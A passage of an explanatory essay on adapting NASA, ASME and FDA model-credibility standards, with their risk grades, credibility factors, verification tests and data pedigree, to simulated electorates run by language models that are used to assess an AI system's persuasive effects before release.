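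Terms such as "small group" and "many people" would still need numbers. At NASA, a project's managers settle the numbers with a technical authority. An AI developer should not set them alone, because it gains from a lenient scale and the people whose beliefs are at stake are outside the company. A regulator or an elected body would be better placed to set them.

### When real evidence is missing

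In this method, data on real people lower the model's influence by giving decision-makers other evidence to rely on, and they can also serve as the comparator that validates the model. When a developer has no such data, the model has controlling influence, so the method's demands are strictest, and the developer has no way to validate the model.

For most decisions this is the right result, even if it can look like a flaw in the standards. No one should settle a serious question with an untested model alone. The greater danger is that the team will look for a way to lower the risk grade.

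A developer can legitimately lower the risk of relying on a simulation by changing what it is used for. *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, a set of ASME subcommittee slides from before VV 40's publication, advises users who cannot achieve their testing plan that they might need to redefine the context of use, which would change the risk and the amount of evidence required. For example, a developer could stop using a simulation to approve a release and use it only to choose experiments. But a developer could also keep using the simulation to approve the release and convene a panel of experts who have seen only its output. The paperwork would then list "expert judgement" as additional evidence, and the simulation's influence on the decision would appear to fall, even though the experts' agreement would add very little evidence.

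The FDA's example of the vials suggests a better remedy. A developer could release the AI system to a small random sample of users, measure what happens to their beliefs and compare them with people who did not get access. This would be equivalent to measuring the volume in some vials from each batch. Unlike vials, however, users influence one another, so a small sample can reveal how the system affects its users but much less about how their friends and neighbours respond once millions of people are using it. The developer would rely less on the simulation to estimate the direct effect but would still depend on it to estimate the spread, so the two estimates should be graded separately.

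The grade also depends on which way the decision could go wrong. Suppose the developer has only a simulation to go on, so its influence is controlling. If it wrongly indicates danger, the release might slip by a few weeks, which could count as a minor consequence, and the grade is yellow. If it wrongly indicates safety, the AI system might reverse a close vote, which is a significant consequence under the invented row, and the grade is red. The same untested simulation might therefore be enough to justify a pause but far from enough to justify a release. A delay is usually easier to reverse than an election, though a developer might object that it isn't minor when competitors are moving fast, and it can also deprive people of a useful product.

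When collecting the missing data would be unethical, as with a riot, a red grade at least shows that the regulator has no good evidence of safety.

### Cox's objections to risk matrices

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, published an influential critique of risk matrices in 2008. The matrices Cox examined rank hazards by frequency and severity, but the same arithmetic can test NASA's matrix. Let *w* be the probability that a wrong result from the model would produce a wrong decision, and let *L* be the resulting loss on a scale from 0 to 100. The expected loss from a wrong result is then

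$$R = w \times L$$

We can divide each scale into five equal bands, one for each of NASA's levels. These numbers are only an illustration, since NASA does not define influence as a probability.

One of Cox's objections is that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. A use of a model with *w* = 0.39 and *L* = 59 has minor influence and a moderate consequence, so it is green, and its risk *R* is about 23. A use with *w* = 0.41 and *L* = 21 has moderate influence and a minor consequence, so it gets the higher grade, yellow, although its *R* is only about 9, less than half that of the green use.

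Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. According to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the argument, such patterns are common because many situations mix frequent small risks with rare large ones. For example, if each use a team had to compare were close in both quantities to one of the two uses above, the matrix would put every green–yellow pair in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get half of them right.

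In engineering, a model's influence may well fall as consequence rises, because teams run more physical tests before dangerous decisions. Social simulation probably has the opposite pattern. Researchers cannot ethically test the worst harms, so the simulation has the most influence where the consequence is greatest. This makes Cox's worst case less of a threat, but it strengthens another of the objections, that a matrix gives the same grade to very different risks. On the illustrative scale, red covers every value of *R* from 32 to 100. Real harms have no upper limit, so the catastrophic column would include both one voter's death from an injury and a stolen national election. If most important uses of social simulation are red, the matrix cannot help a regulator decide which one to examine first.

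Cox made two further objections. The first is that an organisation cannot use the categories to decide where to spend its money, because the matrix leaves out costs. A red use may need one cheap trial while a yellow one needs years of work. The second is that the ratings are subjective, so two honest analysts may place the same uncertain harm in different columns.

Defenders of matrices accept many of these limits but reply that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper was a poor one. Better definitions would reduce disagreement between raters but would not prevent the ranking error above, which comes from dividing a continuous scale into bands.

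NASA's matrix does meet the minimum condition Cox proposed, that every risk in the highest category should be greater than every risk in the lowest. With the equal bands used here, *R* is at most 24 in a green box and at least 32 in a red one. The yellow boxes run from 0 to 48 and overlap with both, which gives some support to NASA's decision to leave them to people's judgement.

Cox was concerned with organisations that use matrices to choose which hazards to reduce. NASA instead offers its matrix as a way to communicate how critical a decision is, and M15 describes its assessment table as a tool for communication between companies and regulators. A wrong grade can still lead a team to collect too little evidence, but the people discussing the grade may notice the mistake before anyone acts on it.

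*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the categories with numerical ranges and probability distributions, which express uncertainty openly. A team can estimate a range for the number of votes that might change, but there is no accepted unit for a simulation's influence on a committee. The team could combine the two methods by estimating the harm as a range and checking whether the colour changes within that range. If the harm could be anywhere from moderate to catastrophic, a simulation with controlling influence is red across the whole range. With moderate influence, the grade runs from yellow to red, and the team should either narrow the range or plan for red.

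## Turning risk into required evidence

Suppose a team grades its simulation of Ana's state as red. The team knows it needs strong evidence, but not which tests to run. A flawless program can still give wrong results if its assumptions about people are false or someone mistyped the inputs. ASME and NASA therefore divide the assessment into credibility factors, each covering one aspect of a model or its testing. For each factor, the team sets a credibility goal, the level of evidence it requires, before testing begins.

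### ASME's 13 factors

VV 40 has 13 credibility factors, according to ASME's *An Emerging Regulatory Framework for Medical Device Simulation*. They cover verification, validation and applicability. Applicability is how relevant the validation evidence is to the conditions and outputs of the intended use.

| Activity | Factor | What the team examines |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification: code** | Software quality assurance | How developers control versions, test changes and record faults |
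| | Numerical code verification | Whether the program correctly solves problems with known answers |
| **Verification: calculation** | Discretization error | Error from dividing space or time into steps |
| | Numerical solver error | Error from solving the equations approximately |
| | Use error | Mistakes by the people who run the model |
| **Validation: model** | Model form | The effect of the model's equations, rules and simplifications |
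| | Model inputs | How uncertain the input values are and how much they matter |
| **Validation: comparator** | Test samples | The number and characteristics of the objects or people in the real test |
| | Test conditions | The range of conditions in the real test |
| **Validation: assessment** | Equivalency of input parameters | Whether the model and the real test had the same inputs |
| | Output comparison | How closely the model's outputs match the real ones |
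| **Applicability** | Relevance of the quantities of interest | Whether the team validated the outputs on which the decision depends |
| | Relevance of the validation activities | How close the tests came to the context of use |

Rating each factor separately can reveal a weakness that the word "validated" would hide. Suppose a developer compares its simulated voters with 5,000 real volunteers, which is strong evidence on the test samples factor. The volunteers talked to the AI system for 10 minutes, but the simulated voters talked to it for 30. If opinion shifts in proportion to time, simulated voters who respond only a third as strongly per minute will match the volunteers. The weakness is in another factor, equivalency of input parameters, so recruiting more volunteers would not fix it.

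For each factor, the team needs a gradation, a series of levels of rigour. The FDA gives an example for the number of samples in a bench test: one sample, several but too few to be statistically relevant, or a statistically relevant number. Most VV 40 factors have three levels, though some have two or four. A team could cite a medium model risk to justify choosing the middle level.

What counts as a statistically relevant number depends on the effect that the team is looking for. In a trial that compares support for the ballot proposal in two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

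$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here *p<sub>1</sub>* and *p<sub>2</sub>* are the shares of each group that support the proposal. The constants are set to give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% requires about 385 people in each group, while detecting a rise from 50% to 53% requires about 4,350. A gradation for a social simulation should therefore specify the smallest effect that matters, because "a large sample" could mean either number.

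### NASA's 11 factors and the scale from 0 to 4

NASA divides its factors between two assessments, one of the model's capability and one of the results. The team must complete the capability assessment by the time it releases the model.

| Assessment | Factor | Question |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability of the model** | Data pedigree | Can the team trace the data used to build the model, and are they good enough? |
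| | Verification | Did the developers build the model correctly, to its specification? |
| | Validation | Do the results match the referent, and how close is the referent to the real system? |
| | Development technical review | Who reviewed the model, how thoroughly and how independently? |
| | Development process and product management | How well did the developers manage their work? |
| **Results of the analysis** | Use assessment | How well does the proposed use match the permissible uses and earlier successful ones? |
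| | Input pedigree | Can the team trace the data used to run the model, and are they good enough? |
| | Uncertainty characterization | Where does uncertainty come from, and how does it affect the results? |
| | Results robustness | How well does the team know what the results are sensitive to? |
| | Use and analysis technical review | Who reviewed the analysis, how thoroughly and how independently? |
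| | Use process and product management | How well did the analysts manage their work? |

Four of these factors concern reviews and management. VV 40 has no direct equivalent for them apart from software quality assurance. NASA also wants teams that build a model with someone else's software to assess both the software and the model, and warns that the software sometimes gets too little attention. A team that rents a language model from another company to speak for Ana would have to assess both the language model and its own simulation, although the team may know little about how the company trained the language model.

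Each factor gets a level from 0 to 4. Level 0 always means insufficient evidence, and level 4 is the strongest. The levels for managing development show how the scale works:

- **Level 1:** The team has defined roles and responsibilities in an informally documented process, and uses informal methods to control versions of the model.
- **Level 2:** The team has formally documented and approved the process and the requirements for the model, and controls versions by formal methods.
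- **Level 3:** The team follows the process rigorously, measures and documents its compliance, and controls versions rigorously.
- **Level 4:** The team uses measurements, including feedback from users, to improve both the process and the model.

Teams get no partial credit, so one that does everything on level 3 except measure its compliance stays on level 2 and can't claim 2.8. This makes the scale coarse, since two teams on level 2 may differ a good deal, but it leaves teams less room to argue for a slightly higher score.

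### Why an average would mislead

NASA advises against combining the levels into one score, because the factors are largely independent. Take two simulations with invented levels for capability:

| | Data pedigree | Verification | Validation | Technical review | Management | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation P** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.4 |
| **Simulation Q** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

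Simulation P has the higher average, although its developers have no evidence that it behaves like real people and no outsider has reviewed it. Excellent management cannot make up for the missing evidence or the missing review.

The average also depends on arbitrary labels. The numbers 0 to 4 put the levels in order, but the step from 0 to 1 need not equal the step from 3 to 4. NASA lets projects change the labels. If a project called the same five levels 0, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the average would be 3.6 for P and 4.0 for Q, so the ranking would reverse without any change in the evidence.

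Using the lowest level as the overall score would stop strong factors from hiding weak ones. However, a manager who saw only simulation P's resulting score of 0 would not know whether to commission a trial or tidy the records. NASA suggests charting the level achieved on each factor beside its threshold, so that decision-makers can see every shortfall.

### The FDA's eight kinds of evidence

The FDA's 2023 guidance, which allows for more than bench tests, adds another step. Before choosing factors, a manufacturer identifies which kinds of credibility evidence it will collect. The guidance has eight categories, and the examples in the right-hand column apply them to a simulated electorate:

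| Category | Possible example in a social simulation |
|---|---|
| **1. Code verification results** | Tests for errors in the program that runs the voters |
| **2. Model calibration evidence** | A good fit to the poll that modellers used to tune the voters |
| **3. Bench test validation results** | A match with volunteers in a controlled experiment |
| **4. In vivo validation results** (from animals or patients) | A match with people who use the AI system in daily life |
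| **5. Population-based validation results** | A match between the spread of opinion among simulated voters and in a real population |
| **6. Emergent model behaviour** | Known social patterns that appear although nobody programmed them |
| **7. Model plausibility evidence** | Reasons for believing the rules and assumptions |
| **8. Calculation verification and uncertainty analysis in the conditions of use** | Estimates of numerical error and uncertainty for the actual campaign |

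The FDA does not rank the categories, but they differ in strength. If modellers adjust Ana's responsiveness until the simulation reproduces a poll result of 54%, the match shows only that the adjustment worked. Pathmanathan said at the FDA's webinar that good calibration can support a model but often only complements validation.

The FDA recommends that every submission include evidence on the code, on numerical error, and on the model's ability to reproduce the real world. It accepts either validation or "other evidence" of that ability, which can be calibration, emergent behaviour or plausibility. This flexibility is reasonable for a heart model built on established physiology, but it would be dangerous for a population simulated with a language model, because fluent, lifelike replies can make the simulation seem plausible even if the simulated voters change their minds far too easily.

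The FDA's guidance excludes standalone machine-learning models. For hybrid models, Pathmanathan advised manufacturers to separate the parts as far as possible and consult the agency early about the machine-learning part. That separation would be hard in a simulation where a language model writes every reply and each reply affects the next. There is little other guidance to draw on. At a March 2024 workshop held by In Silico World, an EU-funded project on simulated medical trials, participants agreed that they were far from a consensus on how to assess data-driven and hybrid models. The International Electrotechnical Commission had approved a working group in September 2023 to extend VV 40's approach to machine-learning predictors.

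A simulated trial also contains several models, and a team may need evidence for each. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes models of the patient, the device and sometimes the clinician. Some trials add a model that converts an engineering result, such as how far an implanted wire has moved, into a clinical outcome, such as the rate of complications. A simulated election needs a similar step to convert opinions into votes. If that step counts everyone with an opinion above 0.5 as a vote for a candidate, but many of those people stay at home, the simulation can produce the wrong election result even when its opinions are accurate.

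Under the EPA's 2009 guidance, reviewers should consider four broader questions: how the developers applied sound science, how well the quantity and quality of the data support the choice of model, how closely the model approximates the real system, and how well it performs its task while meeting the project's quality objectives. These questions apply to almost any model, including one based on machine learning, but the EPA does not define levels for them.

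### A plan for testing simulated patients

The closest precedent for a social simulation is probably *A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model* (Curreli, Di Salvatore and colleagues, 2022), which applied VV 40 to an agent-based model of the immune system during tuberculosis treatment. Each simulated patient has 22 inputs, such as age, vitamin D level and the number of bacteria in a sputum sample. The agents are bacteria, immune cells and molecules, which move around a two-dimensional area and interact according to rules, partly at random. The precedent is imperfect because biologists know much more about these cells than modellers know about voters.

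The question of interest was which dose of a new therapeutic vaccine, given to people who already have tuberculosis, would produce the strongest immune response. The model would estimate the response from the concentration of interferon-gamma, a protein that helps the body fight the infection. Developers would use the estimate, along with earlier clinical results, to help choose doses for a phase II (mid-stage) trial in patients.

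Curreli and colleagues rated model influence as low because clinical studies would largely determine the final dose. They rated decision consequence as medium. A moderately wrong dose might make the treatment slightly less effective, but they expected no serious safety problem, and a later trial would expose a grossly wrong dose. The resulting model risk was medium-low. The later trials help lower both ratings, so the same safeguard may be counted twice.

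They then set a goal for each group of factors:

| Factors | Goal | Planned check |
|---|---|---|
| **Code verification** (software quality assurance, numerical code verification) | Low | Repeat a benchmark in which a second exposure to a bacterium should almost double the antibody response |
| **Calculation verification** (existence, uniqueness and use error; input/output exploration; consistency and sample size) | Medium | Run 100 combinations of inputs at every permitted dose, then 1,000 runs that differ only in their random elements |
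| **Computational model** (model form, model inputs) | Medium | Change key assumptions and six key inputs; interferon-gamma should change by less than 10% |
| **Comparator** (test samples, test conditions) | Low | Use one published clinical trial |
| **Assessment** (equivalency of input parameters, output comparison) | Low | Compare one output, interferon-gamma, on three days |
| **Applicability** (relevance of the quantity of interest and of the validation activities) | Medium | Confirm that the output is relevant and the tests partly overlap with the intended use |

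The factors for calculation verification differ from ASME's because an agent-based model may have no equations to solve approximately. The team would instead check that the model gives a solution, that the solution is unique when the random elements are fixed, and that no combination of inputs produces absurd results. Interferon-gamma had to stay within biologically acceptable limits. The standard deviation of each output divided by its mean could not exceed about 70%, the typical variability in multicentre clinical studies.

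For the 1,000 random runs, the team would measure how badly two standard curves, the Gaussian and Student's *t*, fitted the results. The model would count as consistent if

$$0.8 \le \frac{KL_S}{KL_G} \le 1.2$$

where *KL<sub>S</sub>* and *KL<sub>G</sub>* are the misfits of the Student's *t* and Gaussian curves. This is a precise criterion, but it has a weakness. A ratio near 1 means that the two curves fit about equally well or equally badly. If half of the runs of a simulated election ended in a landslide for each side, both curves would fit badly and the ratio could still pass. The plan also includes a visual check of the histograms, which would probably catch this.

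Curreli and colleagues planned to compare their model's results with a trial of the vaccine RUTI in 96 South Africans with latent tuberculosis, an infection without active disease. Participants received a placebo or 5, 25 or 50 micrograms of vaccine, in two injections four weeks apart. The comparison would include only the HIV-negative participants, 12 in each arm, and therefore 36 vaccinated people across the three doses. The researchers would simulate 100 patients for each dose. The extra simulated patients would reduce random variation in the model's results but add no information about real patients.

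The comparator was still fairly demanding. *Safety, Tolerability, and Immunogenicity of the Novel Antituberculous Vaccine RUTI* (Nell et al., 2014) found that the response in HIV-negative participants peaked at 25 micrograms and fell at 50, though it called for further studies to confirm the fall. A model in which more vaccine always produced a stronger response would fail to reproduce this.

The plan calls for comparing simulated and real responses using graphs and measures such as percentage differences, but it sets no maximum difference. Even a 10% limit might not prevent the wrong choice of dose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the real responses to the three doses are 60, 100 and 90, and the model predicts 60, 95 and 98. Every prediction is within 10% of the real value, yet the predicted best dose is 50 micrograms when the actual best dose is 25. The team could have added a criterion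 that the model must predict the best dose correctly.

### What regulators said about the plan

The company Mimesis took the method to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in September 2022, the month the plan was published. The only detailed public account seems to come from In Silico World, whose members prepared the request. At an informal meeting that November, EMA's team strongly suggested narrowing the context of use. The developers had not specified whether patients had latent or active disease, what type of vaccine they would receive, whether their infection resisted drugs, or details such as age and HIV status.

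The developers revised the request, and in July 2023 EMA sent them 17 issues to address. A central objection was that nobody had established a link between changes in interferon-gamma levels and the prevention of active tuberculosis, so EMA was not convinced that those changes could guide the choice of dose. This output had looked like one of the plan's strongest points. Curreli and colleagues had judged it "fully relevant" because researchers already used it to measure immune response. A social simulation could face the same objection if it predicted survey answers well but nobody had shown that those answers predicted votes.

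EMA adopted its advice in December 2023, and the developers obtained a letter of support. The agency wanted more clinical data on interferon-gamma, pointed to limits in the validation, and suggested extending the work to other vaccines and doses. Musuamba Tshinanu's slides on EMA's experience, *Regulatory perspective on qualification of Modelling and Simulation based methods*, explain that letters of support help applicants obtain more data. Such a letter does not endorse the model for use. For a positive opinion, applicants had submitted raw data and code, and EMA's team had run some of the analyses itself.

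It is unclear whether the developers carried out the whole plan. In Silico World describes the intended comparison with the trial but gives no results, and none appear to have been published elsewhere. The plan is a good precedent for how to set goals, but without results it provides no evidence that an agent-based model can meet them.

The required evidence can cost more than the model is worth, as another request from the same consortium shows. The model predicts hip fractures and was intended for use in trials of osteoporosis drugs. The consortium proposed to validate it with data on about 100 patients, four of whom had broken a hip, but EMA wanted a full-scale clinical trial. According to Musuamba Tshinanu's slides, the applicant thought it highly unlikely that anyone would pay for such a study merely to improve dose-response trials. EMA found the proposal unacceptable. Developers of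 a social simulation may likewise find it cheaper to study real people and do without the simulation.

European regulators are still working on the rules for such models. A joint workshop of the national medicines agencies and EMA (HMA/EMA) included sessions on acceptance criteria and agent-based models. VPH Institute's *VPH commends EMA's Mechanistic Modelling Guideline Initiative urging broader scope* reports that Pappalardo and Viceconti, who co-wrote the plan, joined a call for EMA to name agent-based models explicitly in a planned guideline.

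### No formula from risk to evidence

None of these standards has a formula that converts a risk grade into a required level for each factor. ASME asks only that credibility be commensurate with the risk. NASA encourages managers, technical authorities and customers to set thresholds but doesn't specify which level each grade requires.

At the FDA's webinar, an engineer from a device company asked which goal to choose when the risk falls between two levels. Pathmanathan replied that the higher level is the default, but that a manufacturer can try to justify any level. His colleague Finn Donaldson added that some factors will be above the overall risk grade and others below it.

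A good argument for this freedom is that a simulation can need much more evidence for some factors than for others. The program for Ana's bounded-confidence rule might be fifty lines long, so a few days of checking could be enough even for a red use, but the same simulation would need very strong evidence about real people. A formula that set every factor to the same level would either waste effort on the code or set too low a standard for the comparator.

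The danger is that teams will set their goals to fit the evidence they already have. Curreli and colleagues explain that they set low goals for the comparator and assessment because the available trial covered only one vaccine and gave limited information about patients and test conditions. This does little harm when model influence is low, and they planned more extensive validation before using the model to replace clinical experiments. But a developer with no evidence except a simulation could use the same reasoning to set a low goal for the comparator because no suitable trials exist, then meet that goal and report complete success.

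To prevent this, the developer should base the goal on the risk grade and then report that it cannot meet that goal. One of NASA's charts might then show a validation threshold of 3 and an achieved level of 0. The decision-maker would see the gap, which a lower threshold would have hidden.

### Why the goals come first

A team that chooses its criteria after seeing the results can make a poor model look good. Suppose a simulation has ten outputs, and each has a 20% chance of matching real data by luck. If the matches are independent, the chance that at least one output will match is

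$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

A team that reports whichever output matches best will therefore find a match by chance about nine times in ten, compared with only one time in five if it names one output in advance.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers explain before testing why the planned evidence would be sufficient, and submit the whole plan to the agency for comment. After testing, they explain whether the evidence they obtained is sufficient. They can still argue that a missed goal does not matter, but reviewers can compare that argument with the original plan.

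Setting goals early does not help if the goals are too easy. The FDA lets manufacturers define their own gradations, so a developer could define 10, 20 and 30 volunteers as low, medium and high, then claim the top level with 30. Someone outside the team needs to approve both the gradations and the goals.

Goals also lose some of their value when the team already knows the data. Three years before the tuberculosis plan, *Predicting the artificial immunity induced by RUTI® vaccine against tuberculosis* (Pennisi et al., 2019) reported that the simulator's interferon-gamma results agreed well with a phase II trial of RUTI at 25 micrograms. *Moving forward through the in silico modeling of tuberculosis* (2020) also reported agreement with a phase II trial. Both papers seem to refer to the trial that later became the comparator. The developers were open about these comparisons, but they had a good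 idea of how the model would perform before they wrote the plan.

The same problem could arise with well-known persuasion experiments, because their results may also be in a language model's training data. A new experiment is a better comparator if the team sets its goals before anyone sees the results. The tuberculosis developers may have had a chance to do this, because CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes plans for phase IIb trials of RUTI alongside work to extend the simulator.

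## Checking the program and the origin of its data

A team should verify its program before it compares the results with data from real people. Otherwise it can't tell what caused a mismatch. If simulated voters respond too weakly, the theory of persuasion may be wrong, or the code may contain a typing error. A good match can mislead too, because a bug that halves every response can cancel out a mistaken rule that doubles it. NASA (2026), in its handbook on applying the standard, calls validating a model before fully verifying it "a highly risky practice".

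### How engineers verify a program

Code verification looks for errors in the program. Engineers run the program on a problem whose exact answer they know from mathematics and compare its output with that answer. Calculation verification estimates the numerical error in the program's solution to the problem they actually want to solve. The exact answer to that problem is unknown, and Viceconti and colleagues remark that there would otherwise be little reason to build a model.

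Much of this error arises because a computer cannot handle continuous space or time. A program that calculates airflow divides the space into a grid of cells, and smaller cells give a smaller error but take longer to compute. If the error is proportional to the cell size raised to a power *p*, halving the cell size divides the error by 2<sup>*p*</sup>. Engineers know from theory what *p* should be, so they can refine the grid several times and check whether the error shrinks at the expected rate. Viceconti and colleagues call this the most stringent form of code verification.

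Engineers can also use grid refinement when they don't know the exact answer. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, applies the method to an air inlet in supersonic flow. The quantity of interest is pressure recovery, the share of the incoming air's total pressure that remains after the inlet slows the air.

| Relative cell size | Calculated pressure recovery |
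|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96178 |
| 2 | 0.96854 |
| 1 | 0.97050 |

The first refinement changes the answer by 0.00676 and the next by only 0.00196, which gives

$$p = \frac{\ln(0.00676/0.00196)}{\ln 2} \approx 1.79$$

Theory predicts 2, and the tutorial puts the difference down to likely causes such as shock waves and an uneven grid. Engineers can then estimate the result for infinitely small cells:

$$0.97050 + \frac{0.00196}{2^{1.79} - 1} \approx 0.9713$$

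With a safety factor of 1.25, the error band is about 0.1%. The engineers now know how much the answer depends on the grid, but not whether a real inlet would recover 97% of the pressure.

### Testing a model without a known answer

A simulated electorate usually has no equation with a known solution, but small parts of it may have one. If Ana receives the same message at position 0.60 at every step, the bounded-confidence rule puts her opinion after *n* messages at

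$$x_n = 0.60 - 0.20 \times 0.7^n$$

Ana should be at about 0.566 after five messages, and a tester can check that the program gives this value. A check like this on one small piece of code is called a unit test. It would catch a minus sign typed in place of a plus, which would move Ana to 0.34 after the first message.

Testers should pay attention to boundaries. The rule moves people only if the gap between their opinion and the message is less than 0.25, so a voter at 0.45 should ignore a message at 0.70. But computers store most decimals as approximations, and in standard double-precision arithmetic 0.70 minus 0.45 comes to 0.24999999999999994. The voter therefore moves to 0.525, and their vote changes from no to yes. NASA's handbook mentions this type of fault, in which a program evaluates a condition incorrectly at its boundary.

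Unit tests reveal little about how thousands of agents behave together. *Verification of an agent-based disease model of human mycobacterium tuberculosis infection* (Curreli, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) proposed a series of tests to check this collective behavior, using the immune-system simulator from the tuberculosis vaccine plan. *Model verification tools* (Russo, Parasiliti Palumbo and colleagues, 2022) presented open-source software for most of these tests. The tests rely on the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws in a run. Testers keep the seed constant to look for numerical faults, and vary it to study the effect of chance.

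| Test | Procedure | Example of a fault in a simulated electorate |
|---|---|---|
| **Existence** | Confirm that the model returns a result for all reasonable inputs | The program crashes if a voter has no friends |
| **Uniqueness** | Repeat a run with the same inputs and seed | Results differ because processors finish their work in a different order |
| **Time-step convergence** | Shorten the time step until the results settle | The outcome depends on whether a step lasts a day or an hour |
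| **Smoothness** | Look for sudden jumps over time | Support leaps overnight because the program delivered every message twice |
| **Parameter sweep** | Sample the whole range of inputs | Some combinations push opinions above 1 |
| **Consistency and sample size** | Vary the seed and work out how many runs are enough | The team reports one unusual run as typical |

For time-step convergence, testers calculate the percentage error

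$$e = \frac{q^* - q}{q^*} \times 100$$

where *q\** is the result with the shortest practical step and *q* is the result with a longer one. The 2021 paper accepts errors below 5%. That limit could be far too loose for an election. If *q\** is final support of 54%, a 5% error is 2.7 percentage points, which is more than the 2-point change that the developer in Ana's state wants to detect. The developer should apply the test to the change in support, because the decision depends on that.

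The modeller also has to say how much time a step represents. If Ana receives one message per step and a step lasts a day, she ends the day at 0.46. If the modeller shortens the step to 12 hours and changes nothing else, she receives two messages and ends the day at 0.502, which is enough for a yes vote. The difference comes from the extra message, not from a more precise calculation.

The smoothness test needs interpretation as well. For each moment, the software takes the output and its three neighbours on either side, then divides the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes by the absolute value of their mean. A high ratio suggests a jump. But the ratio is also high at the top of an ordinary, gentle peak, because the rises and falls cancel out and the mean is close to zero.

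### Results on a model of COVID-19

Russo and colleagues tried their software on a simulator of the immune response to COVID-19. They tracked active TH-1 cells, which help coordinate that response, through nine runs of four simulated months, with time steps from 8 hours to 5 minutes. Compared with the 5-minute run, the final value and the time of the peak had converged at a step of 15 minutes, or 11,520 steps per run. Three runs with identical inputs gave identical outputs. The smoothness test showed sudden early peaks, which the researchers attributed to the cells' reaction to specific foreign molecules.

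These results are encouraging but incomplete. Even with the shortest steps compared with the reference, the correlation between the curves was only about 0.6, so they agreed on the peak time and final value but not over the whole response. The sweep covered 96 combinations of two inputs. For one part of it, the paper reports the same coefficient, 0.3128, for both a weak positive and a weak negative relationship, so one of them must have the wrong sign.

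The software did not yet include the tests for consistency and sample size. A team can estimate the number of runs it needs from how much they differ. If the predicted change in support has a standard deviation of *s* between runs, and the team wants to know the average to within *d* with 95% confidence, it needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

With *s* at 1.5 percentage points and *d* at 0.2, that is 216 runs.

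None of the tests in this series compares the program with its design, so a team also needs unit tests. A program with the minus-sign error could return identical results every time, and those results could settle as the steps became shorter, even though every message pushed voters the wrong way.

### A language model has no specification

When a language model generates Ana's replies, ordinary code still chooses the posts she sees, assembles the prompt, stores her reply and converts her survey answer into a number. The team can test all of this code. One good method is to temporarily replace the language model with the bounded-confidence rule, so that testers can calculate what the output should be.

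In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) built such a switch into a simulation of the market for AI models. In one mode, language models play organisations such as AI companies and regulators, while fixed rules control the scoring and the market. In the other, rules replace the language models, which helps the researchers separate the effects of the market's structure from those of the language models' choices. But all 51 consumer groups follow rules in both modes, so the study doesn't show whether anyone could verify a simulation of a large population in which a language model makes every decision.

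Swapping out the language model also leaves that model untested. Verification compares a program with its specification, but checking whether a model follows "react as Ana would" requires data on real people, which makes the check validation. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, do not provide a specification that can be checked without such data. Viceconti and colleagues point out that machine-learning models contain no equations that a computer must solve approximately, so calculation verification also has little to check.

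The test for uniqueness still applies, but it is harder to pass. A team that runs the language model on its own computers can fix the seed, but a small rounding difference between machines may still change one word and then the rest of the reply. A team that uses a provider's service may not control the seed or the machines.

The number of language-model replies needed limits how many random runs are practical. If each of the 10,000 simulated adults answers one prompt a day for eight weeks, 216 runs require about 121 million replies. Dave and colleagues ran their language-model version with fewer random seeds than the rule-based one, so they relied on the rule-based runs for statistical conclusions.

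### When the provider changes the model

NASA expects developers to do regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after any change to a program, its software libraries or its hardware, in case the change has broken something. A team that rents a language model may not know when to repeat its tests, because the provider could alter the model without changing its name.

The team could send the same prompts every week and compare the replies, but a small set of prompts will miss changes that matter. If 30% of simulated voters accept an argument before an update and 32% accept it afterwards, the team would need about 8,400 independent replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, according to the usual sample-size formula.

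The problem is worse if the provider withdraws the language model. NASA requires projects to keep the data sets and supporting software used in development, partly so that others can re-create the model. Without the language model, reviewers can read the old results but can't rerun the simulation to see what would happen if, for example, the AI system used a different argument.

### Tracing the data

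NASA grades the data used to build a model under "data pedigree" and the data used to run it under "input pedigree". The levels are nearly identical:

| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| **4** | The team knows all the data and can trace them fully to the real system. All are acceptable in accuracy, precision and uncertainty. |
| **3** | The team knows all the data and can trace them to a sufficiently representative referent. All significant data are acceptable. |
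| **2** | The team knows most of the data and can trace them to formal documents. It knows how people established the significant data and has at least estimated the uncertainty in all data. |
| **1** | The team knows some of the data and can trace them to informal documents. It knows the sources of all significant data. |
| **0** | Insufficient evidence. |

In the agent-based model, the data pedigree depends on where Ana's tolerance of 0.25 and responsiveness of 0.3 came from. If researchers estimated them in a documented experiment and reported the uncertainty, the model might reach level 2 or 3. If the modeller picked numbers that looked reasonable, it would reach level 1 at best.

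A population simulated with a language model has two sets of development data, the team's own surveys and the language model's training data. The team may have excellent records of its surveys, but NASA's rule on general-purpose software requires it to assess the language model as well. Few teams can trace that model's training data. A provider's statement that it used web pages and books would not meet level 1, which requires the sources of all significant data to be identified. The significant data here are the texts from which the model learned how people react to persuasion, and the team cannot identify them. NASA gives no partial credit, so the data pedigree is level 0 however good the surveys are.

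The training data are part of the simulation, because the language model supplies every voter's reaction and, under NASA's standard, any data that go into a model are part of it. A developer could fairly treat a spreadsheet as a tool separate from the simulation, because its maker put no assumptions about voters into it.

### NASA's 2026 guidance on AI models

NASA approved the new edition of its handbook, which adds guidance on AI, on 3 February 2026. The handbook advises teams to treat an AI model much like any other model if it predicts how a real system will respond. NASA considers its standard less applicable to other AI, such as generative chatbots that help people with modelling work.

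A simulated electorate is hard to classify under that distinction because it runs on the same technology as a chatbot but is meant to predict what real voters will do. NASA draws the distinction by purpose, so the standard should apply.

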